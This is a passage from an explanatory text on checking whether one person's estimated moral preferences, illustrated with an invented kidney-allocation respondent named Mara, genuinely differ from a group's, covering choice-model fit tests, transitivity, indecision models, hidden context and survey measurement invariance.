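| Mara is half as reliable as the group | −0.81 | −1.66 |
| Half of Mara's answers are coin flips | −0.85 | −1.69 |
| The group has a bias of 0.5 that Mara lacks | −0.41 | −0.75 |
| Mara tends to choose what she values less (β of −1) | +0.41 | −0.44 |

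Different levels of reliability change the size of her gap but never put her on the majority's side. Even if she were perfectly reliable, the gap would be at least 0.85 in size. Only an error that favours one side, in her answers or the group's, could bring it below that.

### How far a model error spreads

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a wrong choice model distorts estimates of people's values. Nobody has an independent record of real people's values to check estimates against, so the researchers simulated people with known values and various biases, such as short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control. They then compared the values inferred under correct and incorrect models.

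Applying the standard model to a biased person often gave very poor results, and could even be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person in a simulated grid heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The standard model treats this limit on planning as a preference and infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one.

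In many cases, a model that assumed the right kind of bias did much better than the standard model, even when it got the strength of the bias wrong. So did a model that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. This suggests that identifying the main bias is worthwhile even when the analyst can't measure it precisely.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about values than perfectly rational behaviour, if the analyst has the right model. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the analyst learned almost nothing. One who planned only three steps ahead behaved in two different ways, which in effect narrowed the four possibilities to two. Slips can be informative for a similar reason. If Mara never slipped, she would choose the same patient 20 times out of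 20 whether her preference was slight or strong. Because she sometimes slips, how often she chooses that patient reflects the strength of her preference, though only in combination with β.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering, a tiny error in the choice model can in the worst case lead to a very large error in the inferred values. The proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the analyst observed. They consider this unlikely in practice, and the theorem does not cover a questionnaire with two options per question.

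Their more hopeful result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to values. Roughly, as a person's weight on something rises, an option that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Under this condition, they prove that:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's true choice probabilities are from the model's, and is zero when they match. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the values move away from the best estimate. If the condition holds, improving the choice model steadily lowers the limit on the error.

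That limit may still be too loose to judge one person's gap. Suppose Mara is indifferent, but an influence missing from the model makes her choose the patient with dependents 40% of the time instead of 50%. The divergence is 0.02, but the analyst will infer log-odds of −0.41 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.16. The theorem allows this error, about eight times the divergence, because 2/c is at least 8 for choices between two options on this scale.

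Hong and colleagues tested their result with simulated biases and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In both tests, the inferred goal became more accurate as the model matched the players' behaviour more closely. But they combined the ten people's recordings into a single model player, so the second test does not show how well the method works for one person who plays unlike the rest.

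The more recent method by Horter and colleagues tries to improve the model by letting β vary from one comparison to another. The analyst cannot calculate the divergence in Hong and colleagues' formula for Mara, because that requires knowing how she really chooses. But the analyst can check whether the model predicts those of her answers that were not used to fit it.

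## Testing whether the choice model fits this person

Mara, the invented respondent, answered her questionnaire on four days, so an analyst can fit a model to her first day's answers and check how well it predicts her answers on the other three. This test takes almost no extra work because it reuses answers she has already given. Other tests need specially designed questions or new models, so it makes sense to leave them until later.

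### Predicting answers the model has not seen

The usual score is the log-likelihood. For each new answer, the analyst takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer, then adds up the logarithms. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a better prediction. On the last three days, Mara favoured the patient with dependents in 24 of 60 questions.

| Prediction for each question | Chance of favouring the patient with dependents | Log-likelihood of the 60 answers |
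|---|---|---|
| Population aggregate | 70% | −51.9 |
| Mara's first day alone | 40% | −40.4 |
| Mara's first day, pooled with the population | 51% | −41.8 |
| Coin flip | 50% | −41.6 |

Mara's later answers are about 100,000 times as likely under her own first-day rate as under the population's 70%. That is strong evidence against the 70% rate for her, and it is hard to dismiss her first day as an unlucky sample from a typical person. But a coin flip predicts the later answers nearly as well as her own rate does, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the personal model describes how she decides. An analyst who didn't include the coin flip could easily miss this.

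When questions vary, a personal model has several weights to estimate, and it may fit the noise in a few answers. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to allocate a kidney between two patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. They fitted several models to 20 of each person's answers and tested them on another 20. One group could also choose to flip a coin. For that group, a neural network had a median log-likelihood of −0.04 per answer on the data used to fit it, which is almost perfect. On the other answers it had −1.15, slightly worse than random guessing among the three responses (−1.10). A personal model may therefore predict badly because the person gave too few answers for a model that complex.

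The test is also unreliable when there are few answers. Suppose the analyst had only Mara's first 20 answers and fitted a rate to ten of them (plus one imaginary answer of each kind, to avoid predictions of 0% or 100%). For someone whose true rate is 40%, the personal model would predict the other ten answers better than the population model about 83% of the time. For a typical person, it would still do so about 35% of the time, by chance.

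If someone compares the same pairs of options repeatedly, their raw choice rates provide a tougher benchmark. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) uses this benchmark to check Bradley-Terry models, the standard choice model with one score per option. Unlike those scores, raw rates can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the raw rates predict new comparisons better, the scores are probably missing something. Huang and colleagues combine this check with three measures of fit: the overall deviance, the largest single residual and the size of the cyclic pattern. They treat a model as likely misspecified if it triggers two or more warnings.

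Huang and colleagues applied these checks to language models that judge other models' answers, not to people. With GPT-5 as the judge, two of eight task categories were likely misspecified. After they removed the sets of comparisons with the most cycles, none were. This improvement is partly circular, because the filter discards the comparisons that scores cannot fit. Similarly, discarding Mara's most puzzling answers would make any model of her appear to fit better.

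Like repeated questioning, prediction cannot expose an error that recurs every time, such as a lasting misreading of "dependents".

### Simulating her questionnaire

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model can produce answers that resemble the person's. The analyst draws a plausible choice rate for Mara from the posterior, simulates 20 answers, and calculates a summary of them. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst checks how unusual the same summary of her real answers is compared with the simulated ones. The summary must be something the fit does not match automatically, so the number of times she chose the patient with dependents would be useless.

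Suppose the patient with dependents appeared on the left in half of the questions, and Mara chose the patient on the left 15 times out of 20. The fitted model includes no effect of side. Its simulations average 10 choices of the left-hand patient and reach 15 or more about 2% of the time, so it is reasonable to suspect a side bias.

The order of the answers can also help test the model's fit. In simulated questionnaires, the answers switch from one kind of patient to the other about nine times. If Mara had repeated every other answer, as in the earlier example, she would have switched only about four times on average, and her standard error of 0.46 would be too small.

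With a more varied questionnaire, the analyst can examine the residuals, the differences between the person's choices and the model's predicted probabilities. If she keeps choosing younger patients more often than predicted, age may belong in the model. The size of the residuals alone is harder to interpret. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) averages them for human and language-model raters, and notes that large values may reflect disagreement between raters, a poorly fitting model or some structure that the model omits. Studying one person rules out the first explanation but not the other two.

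A check of this kind detects only the pattern its summary measures, so testing for several patterns requires several checks. However, a correct model would fail at least one of ten independent checks at the 5% level about 40% of the time.

### The person-fit statistic

Exam designers face a similar problem when a candidate gets easy questions wrong and hard ones right. One of their most popular tools is lz, a statistic that dates from 1985, according to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026). It measures whether a person's answers are less likely than the model would lead us to expect:

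lz = (L − E) / SD

L is the log-likelihood of the person's answers. E and SD are its mean and standard deviation if the model is right. With P as the predicted chance of one of the two answers to a question, they are:

E = sum of [ P × ln P + (1 − P) × ln(1 − P) ]

SD² = sum of P × (1 − P) × [ ln(P / (1 − P)) ]²

Suppose a model predicts each of ten answers with a probability of 0.8, and the person gives the other answer five times. L is 5 × ln 0.8 + 5 × ln 0.2 = −9.16, E is −5.00 and SD is 1.75, so lz is about −2.4. A value near zero would indicate an ordinary fit, and a large positive value would mean the person was more predictable than expected.

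If the model is right, the chance of five or more contrary answers out of ten is 3.3%. Analysts often compare lz with the standard normal curve, which gives a probability of about 0.9% for a value this low. For a questionnaire this short, the normal curve therefore understates the chance of a false alarm by a factor of almost four. Simulating the answers gives a better reference.

Snijders showed in 2001 that when the predictions come from the same answers the analyst is testing, lz does not follow the standard normal curve, even in long tests. He also proposed a correction for questions with two possible answers, though it is exact only in the limit of many questions. Mara's questionnaire is an extreme case because all 20 questions pose the same trade-off. Fitting a rate of 40% to her answers makes L and E identical, and the same would happen with almost any other set of answers.

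If the analyst uses the population's 70% instead, lz is −2.9. This only measures her difference from the group again, not how well the choice model fits her, because someone can follow the model perfectly while holding different values from the group. The analyst should predict her answers from weights fitted to her other sessions.

The statistic also depends on easy questions, because when P is 0.5, both answers are equally likely and neither can count against the model. Close questions reveal the most about where a person's judgment switches, as Boerstler and colleagues pointed out, so a questionnaire needs both easy and close questions.

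### Consistency tests that assume no formula

Some tests make no assumption about how values turn into probabilities. The simplest uses a dominated option, which is no better than the alternative on any feature and worse on at least one. If Mara gives a kidney to a patient who has fewer dependents and would gain fewer years of life, she may have slipped or stopped paying attention. But the analyst has to know which direction she considers better on each feature, because someone who thinks it unfair to favour parents might choose that patient deliberately.

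Testing transitivity requires more comparisons. A person who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Three choices that break this rule are called a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies this classical check to language models. It also describes the Hodge decomposition, which splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a single ranking, a part made of local cycles and a part made of wider inconsistencies.

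With three patients, someone who chooses by coin flip avoids a cycle 75% of the time. With six patients there are 15 pairs to compare, and random choices avoid every cycle only about 2% of the time. Finding no cycles among six patients is therefore good evidence against pure guessing, but it doesn't support the weighted sum in the standard model, because someone who always chose the younger patient would never produce a cycle either. A few cycles among nearly equal patients are also compatible with the standard model, so the analyst should compare the number of cycles with simulations.

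Repeated comparisons allow a finer test that can distinguish hard comparisons from weak preferences. Suppose someone chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Under the standard model, A and C must be further apart in value than either of those pairs, so the person should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. In this example, the moderate form requires more than 60%, and the weak form requires at least 50%. A person who meets only a weaker form may have a clear ranking but find A and C hard to compare. An analyst using the standard model would mistake that difficulty for near-indifference.

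*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows that pooled data can create this pattern even when nobody finds the choices hard. In an experiment where 31 people chose between snacks, 84% preferred KitKat to M&M's and 58% preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, but only 61% preferred KitKat to Fruit Snacks. This happened because some people like chocolate and others like fruit, but most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's. The choice rates for 41.8% of all sets of three snacks violated the strong form, but no violations remained once Si allowed people to have different tastes.

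This explanation could have fitted the data well merely because it was flexible, so Si measured how much random data each model could fit. With five options, varied tastes alone could fit 4.8% of possible choice patterns, and hard comparisons alone could fit 11.7%. Varied tastes fitted the real data better even though that model was more restrictive. This does not prove that all the comparisons were easy, and tests on pooled data cannot show which explanation applies to one person. To test Mara alone, the analyst would need her to repeat each comparison many times. Even with 20 repeats, if she chose one option 60% of the time, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

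When people divide a budget instead of choosing between two options, economists use Afriat's index. Suppose Mara has 12 tokens to spend on transplants. In one round, a transplant costs 1 token for a patient with dependents and 2 for a patient with more years to gain. She funds 2 transplants for patients with dependents and 5 for patients with more years to gain. In another round the prices are reversed, and she funds 5 and 2 respectively. In each round she could have bought the other round's combination for only 9 tokens, so her choices imply that she prefers each combination to the other.

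Afriat's index is the largest share of the budget at which such contradictions disappear. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The index doesn't measure whether the person's values are unusual. Almost anyone scores high when the budgets differ so little that contradictions are nearly impossible, so the analyst should check how random choices would score on the same questions.

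The standard model also assumes that how often people choose an option shows how much the difference matters to them, and even a consistent person may violate this assumption. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and also one without dangerous medical advice, so the choice rates are the same even though the medical advice matters more. Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for the better of two chatbot answers, covering more than 25,000 pairs. Models trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone.

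Whitfill and Slocum also found that the stated amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic curve would predict. This is weaker evidence against the model, because the logistic assumption concerns randomness in choices between the same two options, while their distribution combines thousands of different pairs. Still, asking Mara how strongly she feels about some of her choices would test the model in a way that choice rates cannot.

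### Refitting with rival models

If Mara's answers fail one of these tests, or pass without ruling much out, the analyst can fit other plausible choice models and see whether her gap from the group keeps its sign and rough size. One alternative is a lapse model, in which people answer some share of the questions at random. Another is a lexicographic rule, under which a person compares the patients on the most important feature and considers the next only if the patients tie.

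Self-reports can suggest which rival models to try. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, participants rated how well five strategies matched their own thinking. Two were formal, a weighted sum and a decision tree. The other three were following their gut, choosing the option they would regret least, and choosing the option that would give them the most satisfaction.

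Indecision models cover people who would rather not choose. McElfresh and colleagues first tested the common assumption that such people effectively pick at random. They asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and let only one group answer "flip a coin". In the group that had to choose, 83% of the votes went to the more popular patient in each question. In the other group, that patient got 89% of the votes when coin flips were left out, and 77% when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matched the 83%, so the researchers rejected both ways of interpreting indecision.

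They then defined five models, each with a different trigger for indecision:

- the two patients are too close in value
- the two patients are very far apart in value
- neither patient seems deserving enough
- both patients seem highly deserving
- neither patient is better on every feature

Each model treats not deciding as a third option, with its own score alongside those for the two patients. Under these models, a person who is undecided but has to choose sometimes picks at random and sometimes reconsiders until they reach a decision.

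No model was best for everyone. Among people who had to choose, the two models based on the difference in value had a median log-likelihood of −0.47 per answer on the test questions, compared with −0.55 for the standard model. They typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 63% instead of 58%. That is a real improvement, but the two models scored the same even though they assume opposite causes of indecision, so twenty answers could show which models predict better without showing which cause is right.

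McElfresh and colleagues also report that the weights on age, drinking and dependents were similar whichever model fitted best. But the weights for each model came from a different set of people, so this similarity doesn't show whether Mara's gap depends on the model. To find out, the analyst has to refit both her answers and the group's. The table shows the results for her 40% and the typical person's 70%, ignoring sampling error.

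| Assumed way of choosing | Mara's values, in log-odds | Her gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | −0.41 | −1.25 |
| Everyone answers 20% of questions at random | −0.51 | −1.61 |
| Everyone hesitates over close calls, then flips a coin | −0.61 | −1.89 |
| Mara always chooses the younger patient | Unknown | Unknown |

The third row assumes that someone with no preference would want to avoid deciding a third of the time. Lapses and hesitation change the size of the gap, but not its sign. The problem in the last row is more serious. Suppose the questions also stated the patients' ages, and the patient with dependents was younger in exactly the eight questions where Mara chose that patient. The rule "choose the younger" would then explain all 20 answers, so they would contain no information about how she weighs dependents against extra years.

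An analyst who searches for such rules will find some by chance. Even if eight features have nothing to do with Mara's choices, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of them will match 15 or more of her 20 answers, or predict the opposite of 15 or more. A rule found this way needs testing on new answers. If several models predict the new answers about equally well, the fair estimate of her gap is the range of their estimates.

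Indecision may also be a finding in itself. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which adapts these models to compare people with language models, argues that indecision can signal unresolved moral conflict or a need for further deliberation. Fitting a single set of weights to an undecided person's answers would hide that.

### When fitted reliability is very low

All of these refits assume that the analyst has thought of the right considerations. A very low estimate of the rationality parameter, β, can be a sign that one is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for robots that learn what people want from their movements. Its method estimates β together with the weights instead of fixing it. Scaling up all the weights has the same effect as raising β, so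 the method keeps the overall size of the weights fixed to make values of β comparable.

In their example, a person guides a robot arm as it moves a cup to a table. The robot can consider only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup perfectly close to the table, the method identified the right weights with a high β. A real person's less exact demonstration of the same goal also gave the right weights, with a moderately high β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which the robot could not consider. Every set of weights seemed about equally plausible, and β was as low as it could go.

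Bobu and colleagues propose a warning when the most likely β falls below a chosen threshold for every set of weights. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input. Ignoring it would be a poor choice for someone with unusual values. As β approaches zero, the person's behaviour stops affecting the estimate, which returns to the prior. If the prior comes from the population, a person who cares about something missing from the list will look typical.

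Low β can also mean that the person answered carelessly or that the choice model has the wrong form. Repeated questions help distinguish carelessness from the other explanations. If Mara gives the same answer to a repeated question 90% of the time, a correct model of her could predict at least 90% of her answers. A fitted model that predicts only 65% would be missing something systematic, unless it had too few answers to learn from. These percentages don't show whether the model leaves out a consideration or combines the listed ones in the wrong way.

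A high β is less informative. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something outside the robot's list of considerations, while the robot still explains their behaviour fairly well using that list and mistakes the rest for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list grows, and only more varied input can reveal the missing consideration. They tested the method on robot movements with a few considerations, so its accuracy on moral questionnaires is unknown.

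### What to conclude from a failure or a pass

If the standard model fails for Mara, her estimated gap of −1.25 is unreliable. Her true gap may be larger, as it was under the lapse and hesitation models, or it may concern a consideration that nobody measured. Replacing her estimate with the population aggregate would assume that her real difference is zero, which the failed test does not show. It is more sensible to widen the uncertainty and find out what the model missed.

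A pass also calls for caution, because the test may have been unlikely to detect a problem. Suppose that in a quarter of her questions, Mara picks the patient on the left without thinking. The earlier side-bias check, with its cut-off of 15 choices out of 20, would detect this only about 18% of the time. With a similar false-alarm rate, it would detect it about 55% of the time with 80 answers and 94% with 200.

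## Checking that person and group answered the same question

A person's answers may not be comparable with the group's, even if they are predictable and consistent from day to day. Mara, the invented respondent, could differ from the group because of any of four kinds of context mismatch, and each needs a different check.

| Kind of mismatch | How it might arise for Mara | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | In her set, the patients with dependents also drank more | Predict the group's answers to her questions, or give both a matched set |
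| Different circumstances | She answered at a dialysis clinic and most others at home | Compare her with people who answered at the clinic, and ask the same people in both places |
| A value missing from the list | She cares whether patients contributed to their illness | Collect people's own words about the decision and extend the list |
| Same words, different meaning | She takes "dependents" to mean young children only | Define the term for everyone and ask again |

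### Different questions

So far, the patients in Mara's questions have differed only in dependents and extra years. Suppose the questions also stated how much each patient drank, and the patient with dependents was always the heavier drinker in Mara's set, while both patients drank the same amount in the group's set. Her 40% might then reflect a dislike of heavy drinking that most people share.

The cheaper check uses answers the group has already given. The analyst fits a choice model to them and predicts how the group would have answered the person's own questions:

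group's expected rate = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Here Pᵢ is the predicted chance that a typical member would choose the patient with dependents in the person's question i. Mara's questions all pose the same trade-off, so one prediction is enough. Suppose the group's answers to other questions show that heavier drinking lowers a patient's log-odds of being chosen by 1.0. The typical member's log-odds on Mara's questions would then be 0.85 − 1.0 = −0.15, or a rate of 46%, and Mara's gap would be −0.25 instead of −1.25.

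The more reliable check is to give Mara and a sample of the group 80 new questions in which both patients drink the same amount. Suppose the group still chooses the patient with dependents 70% of the time. The table shows two possible results for Mara.

| Mara's choices of the patient with dependents | Gap on the matched questions | 95% interval (sampling error only) |
|---|---|---|
| 53 of 80 | −0.17 | −0.64 to 0.29 |
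| 33 of 80 | −1.20 | −1.65 to −0.76 |

With 53 such choices, most of the original gap came from differences in the questions. Her log-odds rose by 1.08 once the drinking was equal, so she seems to mind heavy drinking about as much as other people do. The interval still allows a moderate difference over dependents.

With 33 such choices, the difference in questions doesn't explain the gap. Her log-odds have risen by only 0.05, which suggests she hardly considers drinking. She therefore seems to give less weight than the group both to dependents, relative to extra years, and to drinking. On her original questions these two differences nearly cancel out, which is why the check on those questions put her gap at only −0.25. A small gap on that check means the person and the group would answer those particular questions alike, even if their values differ.

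Matching removes only the differences the analyst thought to equalise, so other features, such as age, should vary at random between the two patients. Mixing the matched and original questions in the same sessions also prevents an unusual day from affecting one set more than the other.

### Hidden context

The drinking is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as any information that affects people's answers but is not available to the model learning from them. In the paper's notation, a person's value for option a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the respondent's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the respondent received. Because the model does not receive z, it has to give each option a single score.

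Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard choice model then ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of the students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of value from reading about it and the other 20% gain 10 points. The average student gains 1.2 points, but only 20% of comparisons favour including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

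A low-income student who wants the information will look unusual compared with that aggregate. Her estimate may be accurate, but the gap can't be interpreted without knowing her income. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when context is hidden, even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the average value of each option. The ranking is still correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. In Mara's case, heavier drinking always counted against the same kind of patient, which is much more damaging.

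To detect hidden context, they fit a distribution of scores to each option instead of a single score, and calculate:

r² = B / (B + W)

B is the variance of the average scores across options, and W is the average variance of the scores within each option. A low r² means that much of the variation depends on information unavailable to the model. A test of the method used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. One version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

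Both versions detected the mixing of instructions, but an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one and unmixed data in the other. An analyst should therefore compare r² values only within one version. A low r² also doesn't show what the hidden context is. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who interpret the instructions differently may be judging by different criteria, and the data won't show which criteria each rater used.

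The later work by Saravanan and colleagues gives the range of persistent disagreement that is consistent with pooled answers. If 70% of anonymous answers favour one option, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Asking the same people again would narrow this range, but it would not distinguish a lasting circumstance, such as low income, from a lasting difference in values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise attributes disagreement between raters to ambiguous text, different interpretations and different values, and argues against treating it all as measurement error.

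### Different circumstances

When the analyst knows the circumstances in which a person answered, the simplest check is to compare that person with others who shared them. Suppose Mara answered at a dialysis clinic, and other people who answered there chose the patient with dependents 55% of the time. The gap between her and them is −0.61, about half the gap between her and the whole group.

People at a dialysis clinic are often patients or relatives, whose values may have differed from the group's before they arrived. A difference between their answers and the group's therefore doesn't prove that the clinic changed anyone's answers. To separate the effect of the place from the effect of who goes there, the analyst can ask the same people at the clinic and elsewhere, or randomly assign people to one or the other.

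Circumstances can also affect how reliably people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train language models on human ratings, criticises models that assume each rater has the same rationality parameter in every context. If Mara chose less reliably in a noisy waiting room than at home, her log-odds there would be closer to zero, even if her values were the same. Comparing ratios of weights, as discussed earlier, avoids this problem if the questions are varied enough.

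### A value missing from the list

Even if everyone answers identical questions in the same place, the list of values may omit something that matters to the decision. If Mara cares whether patients contributed to their illness and the list doesn't include this, the analyst will attribute its effect to whichever listed feature tends to accompany it. Like a shared bias, the omission distorts the estimated gap between Mara and the group very little unless she weights the missing value unusually compared with the group or answers different questions.

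In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues present Axies, a method for building a list of values for a particular decision. It starts with a collection of opinions people have written about that decision. A small group of annotators each read opinions one at a time and write down the values behind them, with keywords. The software always picks the opinion least like those the group has already read and the values the annotator has already recorded. This should help bring out unusual concerns that a random sample might miss.

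The annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their lists. They then meet to combine the lists, and the software shows them the most similar pairs of values first. For each pair they decide whether to merge the two values, reword them or leave them alone. Finally, they write a short definition of what holding each value means.

Liscio and colleagues tried the method on 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,221 about local energy policy. Two groups of three annotators each produced a list of values for each topic. The COVID-19 lists included mental health and belonging to a group, and the energy lists included energy independence and landscape preservation. The researchers compared these lists with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten general values, such as security, conformity and benevolence.

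Two policy experts rated how useful each value would be for making policy on each topic, without knowing which list it came from. They rated the values made for a topic well above both Schwartz's values and those made for the other topic. Another 72 people then labelled opinions with values from one of the lists. They used the Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where the Axies values applied. But agreement was low for every list, so even a good list doesn't guarantee that people mean the same thing by its values.

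The evidence that different annotators produce equivalent lists is weaker. Liscio and colleagues call the two lists for a topic consistent because every value in one was associated with at least one value in the other. But they counted two values as associated if the opinions labelled with them overlapped at all, even by a single opinion. The six annotators were also highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. A different group might notice other values or merge a minority's concern into a more common one.

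For the kidney questionnaire, an analyst could collect written comments from many respondents and look for considerations that the eight features leave out. If respondents often mentioned whether a patient had contributed to their own illness, the analyst could add that to new questions and refit the model for Mara and for the group. Asking only Mara for her reasons would be quicker, but wouldn't show how much the group cares about them.

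### The same words understood differently

A question works the same way for everyone if people with the same values have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | value, group) = P(answer | value)

Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. When it fails for a particular question, they call that differential item functioning, a term from educational testing for a question that equally able students have unequal chances of answering correctly.

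Suppose the questionnaire describes some dependents as children and others as elderly parents. If Mara takes "dependents" to mean young children, she may ignore the elderly parents, and her gap from the group should be largest in questions that mention them. Say the typical person chooses the patient with an elderly parent 60% of the time, while Mara does so in 10 of 40 questions, a gap of −1.50 in log-odds. The analyst then tells everyone that a dependent is anyone who relies on the patient, whatever their age, and asks the questions again.

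If the group stays at 60% and Mara rises to 23 of 40, her gap shrinks to −0.10, and the original gap probably came from how she understood the word. If she stays at 10 of 40, she knows that elderly parents count as dependents but gives them less weight, which is a real difference. The group needs to see the definition too, because some of its members may have misread the word in the same way.

For ratings, the usual model is a straight line:

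rating = intercept + slope × value + random error

Researchers test invariance in stages. Configural invariance means the same questions measure the same values in every group. Metric invariance adds equal slopes, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. If two people hold a value at level 3 and the slope is 1, intercepts of 0 and 1 will produce ratings of 3 and 4 on average. Measuring a gap from ratings requires all three kinds of invariance, because a gap is a difference in level.

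*Bringing Values Back In* tested configural and metric invariance for a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, using national samples from 20 countries. Passing both tests would allow researchers to compare how values relate to attitudes in different countries, but not how highly people in each country rate a value. Tests on whole countries also cannot show whether one person uses the scale unusually. A generous rater and a person who cares more will both give higher ratings. To tell them apart, the analyst needs something everyone can rate that is known to be the same for all of them.

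### Anchoring vignettes

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used short descriptions of invented people to check whether respondents were answering the same question. They asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then used the same scale to rate five people who lacked clean drinking water. The five ranged from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence.

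These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes. Because they are the same for everyone, differences in how people rate them should reflect how people use the scale. If y is a person's rating of themselves, and z₁ to z_J are their ratings of the J vignettes from lowest to highest, the corrected score C is:

- 1 if y is below z₁
- 2 if y equals z₁
- 3 if y is between z₁ and z₂
- and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y is above z_J

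In an illustration with three vignettes, one respondent rates herself higher on the scale than another rates himself. But she places herself below the middle vignette, while he places himself above it. Her corrected score is 3 and his is 5, which reverses their order.

The same reversal appeared in surveys of 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted its ruling party out of office. After the correction, the Mexican respondents had more say. Of the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated themselves below Moses.

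King and colleagues had no objective measure of political influence to confirm this, but they had one for eyesight. On an eye-chart test, people surveyed in China had worse vision than people surveyed in Slovakia. A standard model of the self-ratings showed almost no difference between the countries, while the model with vignettes correctly showed worse vision in China. The eye chart and the model use different scales, so this result supports the direction of the correction more than its size.

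The method assumes response consistency, meaning that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the vignettes. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. In interviews for a question about health, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would run 20 kilometres must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and so judged the runner less healthy than someone who could run only five. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* reports that pictures seem to satisfy response consistency better than text does, but that vignette equivalence remains a challenge for both.

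Vignettes correct for differences in how people use a rating scale, so they would suit a project like the one where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They would help little with Mara's answers, because she chooses between patients instead of rating them. King and colleagues also assume that everyone understands the question, so their correction would not reveal that she misread "dependents".

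### Response styles in value surveys

Schwartz's questionnaires can have this problem because people rate how important each value is to them, and people have different response styles. Some agree with almost everything, some prefer the ends of the scale, and some give the answers they think others will approve of.

A common way to correct for a general tendency to give high ratings is to subtract a person's average rating from each of their ratings. Someone who rates security 6, self-direction 5 and tradition 4 then gets scores of +1, 0 and −1, the same as someone who rates them 4, 3 and 2. If the first person really cared more about all three, the subtraction would remove that difference too. It also doesn't correct for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale, which changes the distances between ratings. The adjusted scores are therefore a safer measure of a person's priorities than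 of how strongly they hold their values.

Average value priorities are similar across countries. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared national samples from 13 countries with samples of teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83% of the samples, the order of values correlated at 0.80 or higher with the order across all cultures.

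Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked whether differences in priorities come from individuals, cultures or artifacts of measurement. They used three large datasets, each with a different measure of values, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and only conformity values looked like good candidates for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. They ruled out two other explanations for these results, response styles and the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves by the standards of those around them.

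This makes cultural difference a weak explanation for most large gaps in value priorities, unless the gap concerns conformity. But people within a country can differ widely even when the national averages agree. Similarly, even if response styles don't cause a pattern across dozens of countries, they could still explain one person's unusual ratings.

### When a context-bound difference is real

The five-part sum counts anything that depends on Mara's own circumstances as context mismatch, but a system still has to consider what she wants in those circumstances. The low-income student may want information about grants only because of her income, but she still needs it.

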